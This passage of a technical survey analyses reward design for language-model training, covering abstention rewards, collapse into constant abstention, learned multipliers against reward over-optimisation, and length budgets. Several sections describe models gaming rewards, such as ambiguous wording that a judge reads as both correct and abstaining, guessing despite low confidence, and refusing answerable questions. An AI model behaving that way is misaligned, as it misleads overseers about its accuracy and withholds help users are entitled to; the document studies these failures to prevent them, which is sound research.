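With $w=0.5$ and $D=1$, the break-even confidence falls to 25%. If the model's confidence is accurate and spread evenly between 0 and 1, wrong answers rise from 12.5% to 28% of all questions, and correct answers rise from 37.5% to 47%.

The formula assumes that $D$ is the same for right and wrong answers, as it would be for a preference model that cannot check facts. A preference model that detects some errors does less damage. If correct answers score 1.5 points above an abstention and wrong answers score 0.5 points above it, the break-even confidence is 30%.

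Once $wD$ reaches 1, the model does best by guessing every time, whatever its confidence. If the gap $D$ between answers and abstentions were as large as the 5.89 points between plain and hedged statements in *Relying on the Unreliable*, a weight $w$ of 0.17 would be enough to reach that threshold.

Only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt matter, so adding $wD$ to the reward for every attempted answer has the same effect as subtracting $wD$ from the reward for every abstention. A developer who knows $D$ can therefore restore the 50% threshold by raising the abstention reward by $wD$. The equivalence also means that a training run with an abstention reward of −0.5 shows what a preference score with $wD=0.5$ would do, apart from the score's effect on which answer the model gives.

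### Two-valued and three-valued rewards

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. They tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents. They prompted the models to say "I don't know" when unsure, and used a 70-billion-parameter judge model to compare the models' answers with reference answers.

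Their main reward has three values: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they also trained with a two-valued reward, which gives +1 to a correct answer and −1 to everything else, including an abstention. In a group with one wrong answer and one abstention, the two-valued reward gives both −1 and so provides no training signal, while the three-valued reward scores the abstention higher. The preference baseline in the table below uses a learned reward model and no separate reward for abstaining.

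| Llama-3.1-8B with retrieval | CRAG, correct | CRAG, wrong | Four benchmarks, correct | Four benchmarks, wrong | Four benchmarks, abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Preference baseline | 52.7% | 39.7% | 42.9% | 49.6% | 7.5% |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

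On CRAG, the three-valued reward more than halved the share of wrong answers and increased the share of correct ones. The two-valued reward increased correct answers further but almost eliminated abstention. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the three-valued reward produced 7.8 points fewer correct answers than the two-valued reward, but 28.9 points fewer wrong ones. That is a good trade for any developer who thinks a wrong answer does at least 27% as much harm as a correct one does good.

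The abstentions were also selective. If the model trained with the two-valued reward had withheld 37% of its answers at random, only 33% of its responses would have been correct, compared with 44.4% for the model trained with the three-valued reward.

The preference baseline does not show the drop in abstention that the formula might suggest. With retrieval, abstention barely changed. Without retrieval, Llama's average abstention rose from 14.8% to 21.5%, while correct answers fell from 32.1% to 20.7%. Wei and colleagues do not say how they trained the reward model, so $D$ may have been small or even negative on these prompts, which explicitly invited abstention. They also did not combine this reward model with the three-valued reward, so the experiment does not test the predicted shift in the threshold.

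### Adding a reward for reasoning

Wei and colleagues did combine the three-valued reward $r$ with another learned score. A judge model gave each response a reasoning score $q$ of 1 if its reasoning was useful for answering the question and 0 otherwise. They tried three ways of merging the two on CRAG:

| Total reward | Correct | Wrong | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ alone | 56.6% | 19.4% | 56.6% |
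| Sum: $r+0.5q$ | 55.2% | 19.1% | 59.1% |
| Product: $r(1+q)$ | 56.4% | 19.4% | 54.7% |
| Condition: $q$ if the answer is correct, otherwise $r$ | 54.9% | 19.3% | 55.1% |

Only adding the rewards improved reasoning, and it lowered the share of correct answers by 1.4 points. Multiplying them has the usual sign problem of penalizing useful reasoning when the answer is wrong, since a wrong answer gets −2 with useful reasoning and −1 with useless reasoning. Under the conditional rule, a correct answer with useless reasoning earns no more than an abstention.

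The reasoning score also favours answering. Before training, the judge approved the reasoning in 92% of correct answers, 12% of wrong answers and no abstentions. At those rates, the break-even confidence would be 39% for the sum, 37% for the product and 52% for the conditional rule. Yet the trained models abstained on 24% to 26% of questions under all four rewards. Either training changed the reasoning scores, or the shifts in break-even confidence were too small to noticeably affect behaviour.

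Replacing the judge of correctness with a simple rule-based checker had a much larger effect. The model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and answered almost none correctly. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the checker's failure to recognise partly correct answers and other nuances. False rejections raise the break-even confidence. If a checker rejects half of all correct answers, a model under the +1, −1 and 0 reward has to be certain of its answer for the expected reward from answering to match that from abstaining.

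### Varying the reward for abstaining

Wei and colleagues also trained Llama with three different abstention rewards, again testing it on CRAG with retrieval:

| Abstention reward | Break-even confidence | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The reward in the first row is equivalent to the three-valued reward plus a preference bonus of 0.5 for answering. With it, the model answered 8.6% more of the questions than with the reward in the second row, but the share of correct answers rose by only 1.1 points. A preference for answering of this size would therefore mostly add errors. Raising the abstention reward from 0 to 0.5 removed more correct answers than wrong ones.

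In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found much larger changes in a smaller model. They trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. Correct answers earned +1 and wrong ones −1.

| Abstention reward | Break-even confidence | Granite, correct | Granite, wrong | Granite, abstained | Qwen, correct | Qwen, wrong | Qwen, abstained |
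|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the trend is clear. With a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, neither model abstained. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so abstaining could never have a higher expected reward than guessing.

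The same reward can also fail because a model almost never tries abstaining. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite abstained on 0.03% of questions before training and 0% after reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.25.

Jha and colleagues then used supervised examples to teach the model to abstain, labelling the questions it had got wrong with "I don't know". After this step, the same abstention reward of −0.25 led to 81% abstention and only 8.6% correct answers. A reward of −0.6 led to 26% abstention and 25.2% correct answers.

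### Collapse into constant abstention

The break-even formula treats each question separately, but a network shares its parameters across questions. Before training, Granite was right on 48% of the medical questions it attempted, and Qwen on 71%. Granite stopped answering most questions once the break-even confidence exceeded its average accuracy. Qwen kept answering, and its average accuracy stayed above the break-even confidence in every run.

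*Honesty Is a Race* tests this comparison more systematically. In its experiments, which include abstention on grade-school mathematics, a model can choose a response with a guaranteed reward or attempt one that is rewarded only if a checker accepts it. No run collapsed when the starting model's average success rate exceeded the break-even rate. Some runs that began slightly below that rate also avoided collapse, because training improved the model's attempts before they became too rare.

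The evidence for this race comes from logic problems. In one comparison, the success rate started at 95% of the level needed. All four runs with an accurate checker recovered after an early decline. All four control runs collapsed. In these, the reward for each attempt was random, with the same average at the start, so better attempts received no more reward than bad ones.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the +1, −1 and 0 reward to train Llama-3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, without retrieved documents or written reasoning. With a batch size of 64, the model quickly began to abstain on every question, which left no training signal.

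They trace the collapse to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Among the groups that affect abstention, these were the most common at the start of training. In such a group, GRPO favours abstention whenever it earns more than a wrong answer, however small the difference, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight responses are wrong and one abstains, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65 whether its reward is −0.9 or +0.5. Lowering the abstention reward slightly therefore has no effect in these groups.

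Before training, Llama was right on 41% of the questions it attempted, below the 50% break-even point. Training with a two-valued reward raised its accuracy to 56%. The three-valued reward pushed the model to abstain early, so it never learned many answers that it could have.

### Why the KL penalty may not help

One might expect the KL penalty to pull the model back towards answering. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, show why this can fail. Let $a$ be the probability of answering, $v$ the log-odds of answering, and $v_0$ the log-odds before training. With rewards of +1, −1 and 0, the gradient with respect to $v$ is

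$$a(1-a)\,\big[(2p-1)-\beta(v-v_0)\big]$$

The factor $a(1-a)$ multiplies both the reward term and the KL term. As $a$ approaches zero, both terms become very small, so the KL penalty has little effect when it is most needed.

Suppose a model initially answers 88% of questions and gets 41% of those right, and training has reduced its answer rate to 1%. Its log-odds of answering have fallen by 6.6. With $\beta=0.001$, the value both Wei's and Gao's teams used, the KL term inside the brackets is +0.0066 and the reward term is −0.18, so the push towards abstention is still 27 times as strong as the push against it.

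Under this reward, abstaining is correct on a question that the model answers with 41% accuracy. A model that could set its probability of answering separately for each question would keep answering the easy ones. In the theory of Che and colleagues, collapse requires average accuracy below the break-even point and shared parameters that let hard questions lower the answer rate on easy ones. The mathematical result covers a simplified model and does not strictly apply to an ordinary Transformer, but they report the same effect in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. Within ten training steps, it stopped answering questions that it could still solve.

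The training curve can hide a collapse into never answering, because the average reward improves throughout. At 41% accuracy, answering every question gives an average reward of −0.18, while never answering gives 0.

When answers are already rare, the size of the developer's chosen penalty also stops affecting training under GRPO. A group of eight responses then contains at most one answer, whose advantage is +2.65 if correct and −2.65 if wrong, whatever the penalty. A penalty of 4.5 is meant to make answering worthwhile only above 82% confidence, but the effective threshold in training is 50%.

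Che and colleagues propose training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, with one reward for correctness and another for accurate confidence. Because the developer applies the abstention threshold only when the model is in use, they can change it without retraining. A preference reward could still distort the reported confidence, since reward models tend to score confident responses higher.

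### Rewards that depend on the question

KARL bases the reward for abstaining on the other responses in the group. If at least one response is correct, abstentions and wrong answers both get −1. If none is correct, an abstention gets +1 and a wrong answer gets −1. This is a conditioned reward because it favors abstention only when the model appears unable to answer.

Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use this rule and the other half use a two-valued reward. Under the two-valued reward, groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions give no signal. In the second stage, all questions use the conditioned rule. The first stage gives accuracy time to rise, much like a schedule in *Honesty Is a Race* that starts with generous rewards for attempts and later reduces them.

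| NaturalQuestions | Llama, correct | Llama, wrong | Llama, abstained | Qwen2.5-7B, correct | Qwen2.5-7B, wrong | Qwen2.5-7B, abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Two-valued reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixed three-valued reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

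KARL gives more correct answers than the fixed reward, but also more wrong ones. Which is better depends on how harmful an error is. When wrong answers are subtracted from correct ones, KARL scores higher than the fixed reward on Llama (26.0 against 23.4) but lower on Qwen (2.1 against 6.8). KARL scores higher on both models on the reliability measure that Gao and colleagues use.

The rule itself partly causes the higher error rate. When the other seven responses in a group of eight all attempt an answer, an abstention earns +1 only if all seven are wrong. With accuracy $p$, this has probability $(1-p)^7$, so abstaining has the higher expected reward only when $(1-p)^7>p$, which means accuracy below about 20%. The threshold is 32% in a group of four and 13% in a group of 16, so a developer who changes the group size also changes the acceptable risk of error. In the experiments, abstention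 fell from 56.8% to 40.6% as the group grew from four to eight, but did not fall further at 16.

Both parts of the first stage are necessary. When Gao and colleagues used only the two-valued reward there, abstention disappeared and the second stage did not bring it back. When they used only the conditioned rule, the share of correct answers dropped to 36.0%. Training on questions that the model already answered correctly about 90% of the time also failed. On the test set, the resulting model abstained on 0.5% of questions and answered 51% incorrectly.

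*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead varies the abstention reward continuously. It estimates accuracy $\hat{p}$ from the attempted answers in each group and derives an abstention reward of $1-2\hat{p}$. This is +1 if every attempt is wrong, 0 if half are right, and −1 if all are right.

The break-even confidence remains 50%, because $1-2p$ exceeds the expected reward for answering, $2p-1$, only when $p$ is below one half. But the incentive is twice as strong on both sides of the threshold.

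Putting this reward directly into GRPO raised the average score for abstention by 0.15 points but lowered accuracy by 0.76. On hard questions, a higher reward for abstaining raises the group's mean and so reduces the advantage of a rare correct answer. Pan and colleagues therefore calculate the ordinary advantages first, then add $1-2\hat{p}$ to the advantages of abstentions only. In a group with one correct answer, six wrong ones and one abstention, this raises the abstention's advantage from 0.90 to 1.61 and leaves the others unchanged.

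The results are weak evidence for the method. They come from one random seed, 656 training questions and 20 training steps. On Llama, the adjusted reward gave a better abstention score than the fixed one on 17 of 31 datasets, and 31 coin tosses would give at least 17 heads about 36% of the time. The adjustment also strengthens abstention in groups where every attempt is wrong, and Gao and colleagues blame those groups for collapse, so a longer run might be less stable.

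*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) estimates the model's accuracy on each question before training and gives a larger reward for abstaining on questions the model is likely to get wrong. During training, it lowers the abstention reward if the model abstains too often and raises it if too rarely. This adjustment could offset a preference score that favours answering, without the developer having to measure $D$.

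### Avoiding empty but safe answers

Three categories work for short factual answers, but longer responses can mix correct claims, errors and admissions of uncertainty. Gao and colleagues ran into this problem even with short answers. When a judge model alone classified responses as correct, wrong or abstentions, training encouraged ambiguous wording that could pass as correct if it contained the answer and as an abstention if it didn't. They therefore used text matching to identify abstentions first and sent only the rest to the judge.

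A developer can score each factual claim in a long answer separately, but how the scores are combined matters. If the reward is the share of claims that are true, the model's safest strategy is to make only the claim it is most sure of. Adding another claim raises the expected share only if the model is more confident in it than, on average, in the existing ones.

If each true claim instead earns +1 and each false one −1, adding a claim raises the expected reward whenever the model is more than 50% sure of it. A helpfulness judge with weight $w$ that gives an extra $d$ points per claim lowers this threshold to $(1-wd)/2$, just as it does for whole answers. The developer could give the helpfulness reward only to responses that pass a factuality threshold, but the judge would then provide no incentive to be useful below that threshold.

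*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a judge model to split each response into claims and verify each one. The total reward is the claim score minus 0.2 times a format penalty and minus 0.2 times an information-density penalty, which is intended to keep answers informative.

To see what a weight of 0.2 could do, suppose that the claim score is the share of claims that are true, and that the density penalty is 1 for a nearly empty response and 0 for a detailed one. A nearly empty response with a single true claim then scores 0.8. A detailed response with 20 claims scores 0.9 if 18 are true, but 0.75 if only 15 are. Under these assumptions, a detailed response scores higher than the nearly empty one only if more than 80% of its claims are true.

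*Abstain-R1* (2026) addresses empty refusals in two ways, one of which is to penalise abstention on answerable questions. Without this penalty, accuracy on those questions dropped sharply and false refusals rose. A penalty of −1 gave higher accuracy and fewer false refusals than −0.5, and performance on unanswerable questions remained strong.

On unanswerable questions, the model receives part of the reward for refusing and part for clarifying, so a bare refusal cannot get full reward. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B refused 47.2% of these questions but scored only 2.3% on clarification. Adding examples to the prompt raised the clarification score to 36.7% but barely changed the refusal rate. A reward based only on refusal would not distinguish refusals with clarification from refusals without it.

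## Experiments with multipliers learned during training

Most of the abstention experiments fixed the rewards and then measured how often the model abstained. With a learned multiplier, the developer sets a target rate and training adjusts the weight to reach it. Researchers have tested learned multipliers on language models since 2023, mainly for dialogue, safety and response length. These tests matter to a developer if the final model meets its target and outperforms a model trained with a fixed weight that was tuned as much.

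### Over-optimisation with two rewards

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, ran what they describe as the first study of over-optimisation in combined rewards. They trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to write the next line of conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. One reward was METEOR, which measures how closely a reply matches a reference reply in words, synonyms and phrasing. The other was 1 if a classifier gave the reply the same intent as the reference, such as informing or asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

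Human ratings were too expensive, so the team averaged six other metrics into an evaluation score. Three measured overlap with the reference text, and three measured variety and length. The team chose metrics that would fall when training pushed either reward too far. The study therefore tests ways of handling over-optimisation where it occurs, but does not show how common it is or whether people would like the resulting replies.

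Moskovitz and colleagues trained policies on either the METEOR reward or the intent reward, without a KL penalty, to find where the evaluation score began to fall. In both cases the score rose and then dropped. They call the reward value at the peak a proxy point. They then plotted the evaluation score against both rewards, using data from all the runs, and fitted a smooth surface. The surface peaked at 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent, which differed from the two separate peaks.

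The peaks differ because training on one reward also changes the other. Suppose both rewards start at 0, and quality falls with the squared distance from the point where both equal 2. If training on the first reward leaves the second at 0, quality peaks when the first reaches 2. If the second rises half as fast as the first, the peak comes at 2.4, and if it falls half as fast, at 0.8. If the rewards rise together, a developer who uses the separate peaks as targets will aim for 2.4 on both and overshoot. In the experiment, constrained training did better with the joint targets than with the separate ones.

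### Floors, ceilings and exact targets

Moskovitz and colleagues compared five ways of using these values. All used PPO, and the last three in the table learned their multipliers during training.

| Method | Main objective | Role of the targets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Weighted sum of rewards | None | Below floors and exact targets |
| Squared distance | Closeness to the targets, with fixed weights | Part of the reward | Below floors and exact targets |
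| Ceilings | Weighted sum of rewards | Each reward at most its target | Stayed below the targets, with unstable training |
| Floors | Closeness to the original model | Each reward at least its target | Reached both targets, but intent kept rising |
| Exact targets | Closeness to the original model | Each reward equal to its target | Approximately hit both, with the best final score |

With floors, a multiplier can drop to zero once its reward reaches the target, but nothing pushes the reward back down if it keeps rising. With exact targets, the multiplier can become negative, so training penalises any further increase. Moskovitz and colleagues suspect this explains the small difference between the two methods.

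The version with ceilings maximises the same rewards that it limits. In one run, the multipliers and rewards swung widely. Averaging over several runs can hide such swings.

These results suggest using different types of constraint for JSON compliance and a preference score when training combines the two. Compliance needs a minimum, since there is no reason to limit it if the parser is reliable. The preference score may need an exact target or a maximum, because a learned score can keep rising after quality has stopped improving. Moskovitz and colleagues tested neither a format rule nor a general preference model, so this is only a suggestion.

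### Adaptation or better targets

Moskovitz and colleagues tuned the fixed-weight baseline a fair amount, choosing its weights from 10 initial runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points. The baseline also had one learned multiplier, a KL coefficient that rose and fell to keep the divergence near a target, as in the work of Ziegler and colleagues.

Even with an equal number of runs, the comparison does not separate the benefit of adapting the multipliers from that of choosing good targets. Lowering the targets by 10% made the evaluation score rise faster but level off lower. When the targets were 10% higher, the KL term had too little effect and training over-optimised the rewards. The multipliers adapted by the same rule each time, so part of the gain came from knowing where quality peaks and setting the targets there.

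Moskovitz and colleagues conjecture that adjusting the weights while the policy is learning also helps. They note that training with weights fixed at the optimal multipliers may not reach the solution if several policies are equally good at those weights, as in the JSON example without a KL penalty. This argument applies less clearly to these experiments, because the KL term was the main objective and in theory leaves only one best policy. A run with the weights fixed at the final multipliers would have tested the conjecture directly.

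The best evidence for adapting the multipliers comes from longer training. When the team tripled the number of steps without retuning either method, exact targets gave more stable results than fixed weights. Fixed weights keep pushing the rewards up, so the best weights depend on when training stops, whereas training with exact targets can settle.

### Finding the targets within one run

Ten runs to find the proxy points and one to use them take about 1.4 million training steps. To reduce the number of steps, the team searched for the targets during a single run of 256,000 steps, which took about 20 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 8 to 10 hours for an ordinary run.

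The search for targets used the Nelder–Mead method, which needs only evaluation scores, not gradients. For two rewards, it starts with three pairs of targets. Training moves the policy to each pair, and the evaluation score there is recorded. The search then replaces the worst pair with its reflection through the midpoint of the other two. It moves further in that direction if the new pair scores well and pulls back if it scores badly. If pulling back also fails, it moves all the pairs towards the best one.

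The starting pairs had to be close to the original model's scores, because random pairs led the search to combinations that the policy could not reach, such as very high METEOR with very low intent. Each attempt could use at most an eighth of the run, after which the team evaluated the policy even if it had not reached the target combination.

The search reached a strong final score in less than a fifth of the steps, but it sometimes stopped at a local peak. The range of reachable targets was also small, so one of the starting pairs may already have been good. The team cautions that the search needs further testing on harder problems and with more than two rewards.

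Every attempt also requires a measurement of true quality. The metrics in this experiment were computed automatically, but with human raters, training would have to pause for each evaluation. A JSON developer could avoid part of this search because the customer's software determines the required compliance rate, so only the target for the preference score would require measurements of true quality.

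### A multiplier that reacts too slowly

Moskovitz and colleagues passed each multiplier through a squashing function to keep its weight within bounds. For exact targets, they used the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps the weight between −1 and 1. They had trouble with weights that stayed high after a reward had reached its target, so they reduced the optimiser's momentum.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced the hyperbolic tangent because of the same problem. They used the exact-target method as a baseline for Alpaca-7B, with a learned preference model as the only reward. Their large batches allowed few updates, and the squashed multiplier reacted too slowly. For example, the hyperbolic tangent turns a raw multiplier of 3 into a weight of 0.995, and lowering the raw multiplier by 1 reduces the weight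 only to 0.964. If training instead clips the multiplier itself at 1, lowering it by 1 reduces the weight to 0.

With clipping, the baseline kept the preference score near its target, but the score from a larger reward model, which stood in for true quality, continued to change. Response lengths also varied more unpredictably than under any other method compared. In theory, only one policy reaches a given average reward with the smallest KL divergence, so this drift suggests that training never converged to that policy.

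Dai and colleagues' own method penalises tokens that would be very improbable in the reward model's training data, and reached a higher true score. The result is weak evidence about learned weights in general, because they ran the exact-target method as a baseline against their own and it had only one reward to balance. But it does show that a measured average can stay on target while quality changes. Similarly, a model trained to output JSON could hold its compliance rate at 95% while the content of its objects gets worse.

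### Separate models for reward and cost

Safe RLHF (2023) established the design that most safety experiments use. A model trained on comparisons of helpfulness gives the reward, another model gives a cost for harm, and a learned multiplier keeps the average cost below a limit. The comparison by Peng and colleagues showed that the cost model used in training can rate the resulting policy as safe while another judge rates it as much less safe.

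Li, Ju and Shroff compared plain and optimistic updates on a minimal example of instability and in a language-model test with the public Safe RLHF models. In the example, a policy chooses between two responses with rewards of 1 and 0, but may give the first at most 30% of the time, which is also its rate under the reference policy. At a multiplier of 1, the reward and the penalty cancel, so the best policy is the reference policy. Plain updates kept circling this solution, while optimistic updates converged to it. In the language-model test, the optimistic method scored higher on both helpfulness and safety, though the step sizes favoured it.

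Developers may also tune the limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* describes a run in which the multiplier rose while the average cost exceeded the limit and fell once the cost was within it. The run needed only 20 steps because it started from a model already trained with a fixed multiplier of 2. The limit was 1.495, chosen because it gave a good balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. Such a limit is a tuned setting, like a fixed weight and unlike a compliance rate that a customer specifies.

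### Length budgets

Recent tests on reasoning models mostly constrain length, which a program can measure exactly. In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set a budget $B$ for average response length in tokens and trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on mathematics. The obvious cost for a response of length $L$ is $L/B-1$, but this keeps rewarding shorter responses even below the budget. At a multiplier of 1, an almost empty wrong answer would score as much as a correct answer that used the whole budget. In practice, this cost drove the model towards extremely short responses.

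The policy's reward therefore uses a clipped cost, which is zero for any response within the budget:

$$R = r - \lambda\,\max\!\left(\frac{L}{B}-1,\ 0\right)$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The multiplier still rises or falls with the average length of all responses. Liu and colleagues also cap it at $B/(L_{\max}-B)$, where $L_{\max}$ is the longest response allowed, so that a long correct answer never scores below a short wrong one. They prove that clipping lowers the ideal accuracy by at most $B/L_{\max}$. The experiments are more informative than this theorem, because the bound is about 50 percentage points with a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of about 4,000.

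| Model and budget | Training signal | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, 2,000 tokens | Before training | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| | Correctness only | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| | Fixed length penalty | 47.2% | 3,277 |
| | Learned multiplier | 50.3% | 2,462 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B, 1,500 tokens | Before training | 46.7% | 9,940 |
| | Correctness only | 44.5% | 4,892 |
| | Fixed length penalty | 43.6% | 4,382 |
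| | Learned multiplier | 44.6% | 2,914 |

Training on correctness alone also shortened the responses, probably because the limit of about 4,000 tokens cut off longer ones. Compared with that run, the learned multiplier used 29% fewer tokens on the first model and 40% fewer on the second, with no loss of accuracy. The fixed penalty is a less useful comparison because it appears at only one setting per model. Its responses were a third to a half longer than the learned multiplier's, but a stronger fixed penalty might have reduced that gap.

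On these four test sets, the models exceeded their budgets by 23% and 94%. Training may still have met the target, because the test problems were different and the limit during testing was 32,000 tokens. The first model averaged 1,556 tokens on MATH but 3,976 on the harder AIME problems. An average budget is meant to allow such differences, but as a result, a model that meets its budget in training may exceed it for a customer with harder prompts.

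### Learned and constant penalties

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *LEASH*. They trained separate versions of each model with a learned multiplier and a constant one, using the same one-sided length penalty.

| Model and target | Multiplier | Mathematics, accuracy | Mathematics, tokens | General questions, accuracy | General questions, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
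| 1.5B, before training | | 33.1% | 15,727 | 18.0% | 8,521 |
| 1.5B, 4,000 tokens | Constant | 31.5% | 6,635 | 20.8% | 3,499 |
| | Learned | 33.9% | 5,873 | 21.2% | 3,064 |
| 4B, before training | | 75.5% | 19,553 | 69.9% | 6,912 |
| 4B, 12,000 tokens | Constant | 73.5% | 15,953 | 71.2% | 5,742 |
| | Learned | 74.6% | 14,428 | 70.4% | 5,541 |
| 4B, 8,000 tokens | Constant | 69.9% | 12,072 | 67.5% | 4,910 |
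| | Learned | 70.1% | 12,042 | 69.3% | 4,854 |

The learned multiplier gave higher accuracy than the constant one in five of the six comparisons and never used more tokens. However, the constant was simply the learned multiplier's starting value, 0.1 for the smaller model and 0.2 for the larger. Responses were initially far too long, so the learned multiplier would have risen, leaving the constant run with a weaker penalty.

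A weaker penalty can explain why the constant runs produced longer responses. It less easily explains their lower accuracy in mathematics, since a tighter target clearly reduced accuracy on the larger model. This is some evidence that adaptation itself helps, although the averages include no measure of variation between runs. Confirming it would require a sweep of constant values, including the one on which the learned multiplier settled. At the 8,000-token target, the mathematics results were almost identical.

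Li and colleagues report that the smaller model met its length constraint early in training and that the multiplier then stabilised. The three runs with learned multipliers exceeded their targets by 20% to 51% on the mathematics tests but were well below them on general questions.

Part of the excess may come from how the penalty interacts with wrong answers. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and training clips the total reward to this range. A wrong answer already has the lowest possible score, so the length penalty affects only correct answers, much like the conditioned length reward in NVIDIA's experiments. But the multiplier depends on the length of every answer. On hard problems, long wrong answers could keep raising it, which would increase the penalty on correct answers without shortening the wrong ones.

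*Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) reverses the roles of the two goals by minimising the length budget subject to a minimum accuracy, which a learned multiplier enforces. This could help a developer who knows how much accuracy the product needs but not how long a response should be. Similarly, a developer training a model to produce JSON could maximise compliance subject to a minimum preference score, set relative to the reference policy's score.

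### Applying the results to format and abstention

Published tests of learned multipliers on format or abstention in language models are hard to find. The results of the length experiments apply only partly to these constraints. A yes-or-no format check gives every compliant response the same score, so it has no equivalent of the bonus for ever shorter responses.

A cap on the multiplier can prevent training from reaching the required compliance rate. In *LACONIC*, the cap ensures that the length penalty never outweighs the reward for a correct answer. The corresponding cap in the JSON example is 3, the largest weight at which the wrapped JSON still scores at least as high as the empty object. With $\beta=1$, that weight gives only 69% compliance, so a developer who needs 95% has to remove the cap and prevent empty objects in some other way, for example with a separate completeness check.

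For abstention, the closest thing to a learned multiplier is the adjustable abstention reward in *To Answer or to Abstain*. The target abstention rate for each batch is the share of questions the model is expected to get wrong, so if it would answer 60% correctly, the target is 40%. The adjustment depends only on how far the abstention rate exceeds the target in the current batch.

An adjustment based only on the current excess disappears once the excess is gone. If the basic rewards alone would lead to 60% abstention and the target is 40%, the abstention rate under such an adjustment would tend to settle somewhere between the two. A Lagrange multiplier accumulates past deviations, so it can stay non-zero after the target has been met.

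A true multiplier could have a different problem under GRPO. Suppose training lowers the penalty for a wrong answer when the model abstains too often. In a group with one wrong answer and seven abstentions, GRPO cancels the size of this penalty, as it does with a fixed penalty, so lowering it would have no effect until it reached zero. By then the model might rarely attempt an answer, and training would have few correct answers to reinforce.

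## What developers report about their own training runs

Most of the experiments so far used small models and short training runs. Technical reports from developers of large models show which rewards they used at scale. These reports rarely describe the alternatives the developers tried, so a rule's use in a successful model is weak evidence that it works better than other rules. The developers may have chosen it because it took little compute or because their code already supported it.

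Cost does not fully explain the lack of comparisons. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek puts the cost of processor time for R1's post-training at $82,000, excluding an earlier trial model and the creation of supervised examples. Yet it tested the effect of one of R1's rewards on a separate model with 7 billion parameters.

### Sparrow's normalised sum

In 2022, DeepMind trained Sparrow, a chatbot that answered questions with evidence from the web. The team wanted it to be helpful and to follow 23 rules, such as not offering financial advice. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, trained preference reward models on people's choices between responses, and a rule model to estimate the probability that Sparrow had followed each rule. The total reward for a response was

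$$R = \tilde r + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde c_i - aT - b\,\mathbb{1}[\text{invalid}]$$

Here $r$ is the preference score, $c_i$ is the score for rule $i$, and $T$ is the number of tokens. The constant $a$ is small and $b$ is large. A response was invalid if it broke the dialogue format, in which each turn ends with a marker for the next speaker. The tilde marks a score after the team subtracted its running mean and divided by its running standard deviation. They did this because the preference and rule models had different output ranges.

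Unlike GDPO's group statistics, Sparrow's running statistics covered many prompts, so they did not magnify small differences between the responses to a single prompt.

Averaging over the rules gives each one little weight. Suppose breaking one of 23 rules lowers a response's normalised score on that rule by 5 points. The total reward then falls by 5/23, or about 0.22, which a preference score 0.22 standard deviations higher would offset.

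To choose among finished responses when Sparrow was in use, the team multiplied the scores instead:

$$R_{\text{rerank}} = \sigma(r-\bar r)\,\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} c_i\Big)^{1/n}$$

The reference $\bar r$ is the average preference score on a validation set. The logarithm of the first factor is the transformed score that Wang and colleagues proposed two years later, except that here all prompts share one reference. The exponent $1/n$ weakens the penalty for breaking a rule. If a response has a 1% chance of following one rule and certainly follows the other 22, the second factor is still 0.82. That response needs a preference score only about 0.45 points above average to beat one that has an average score and follows every rule.

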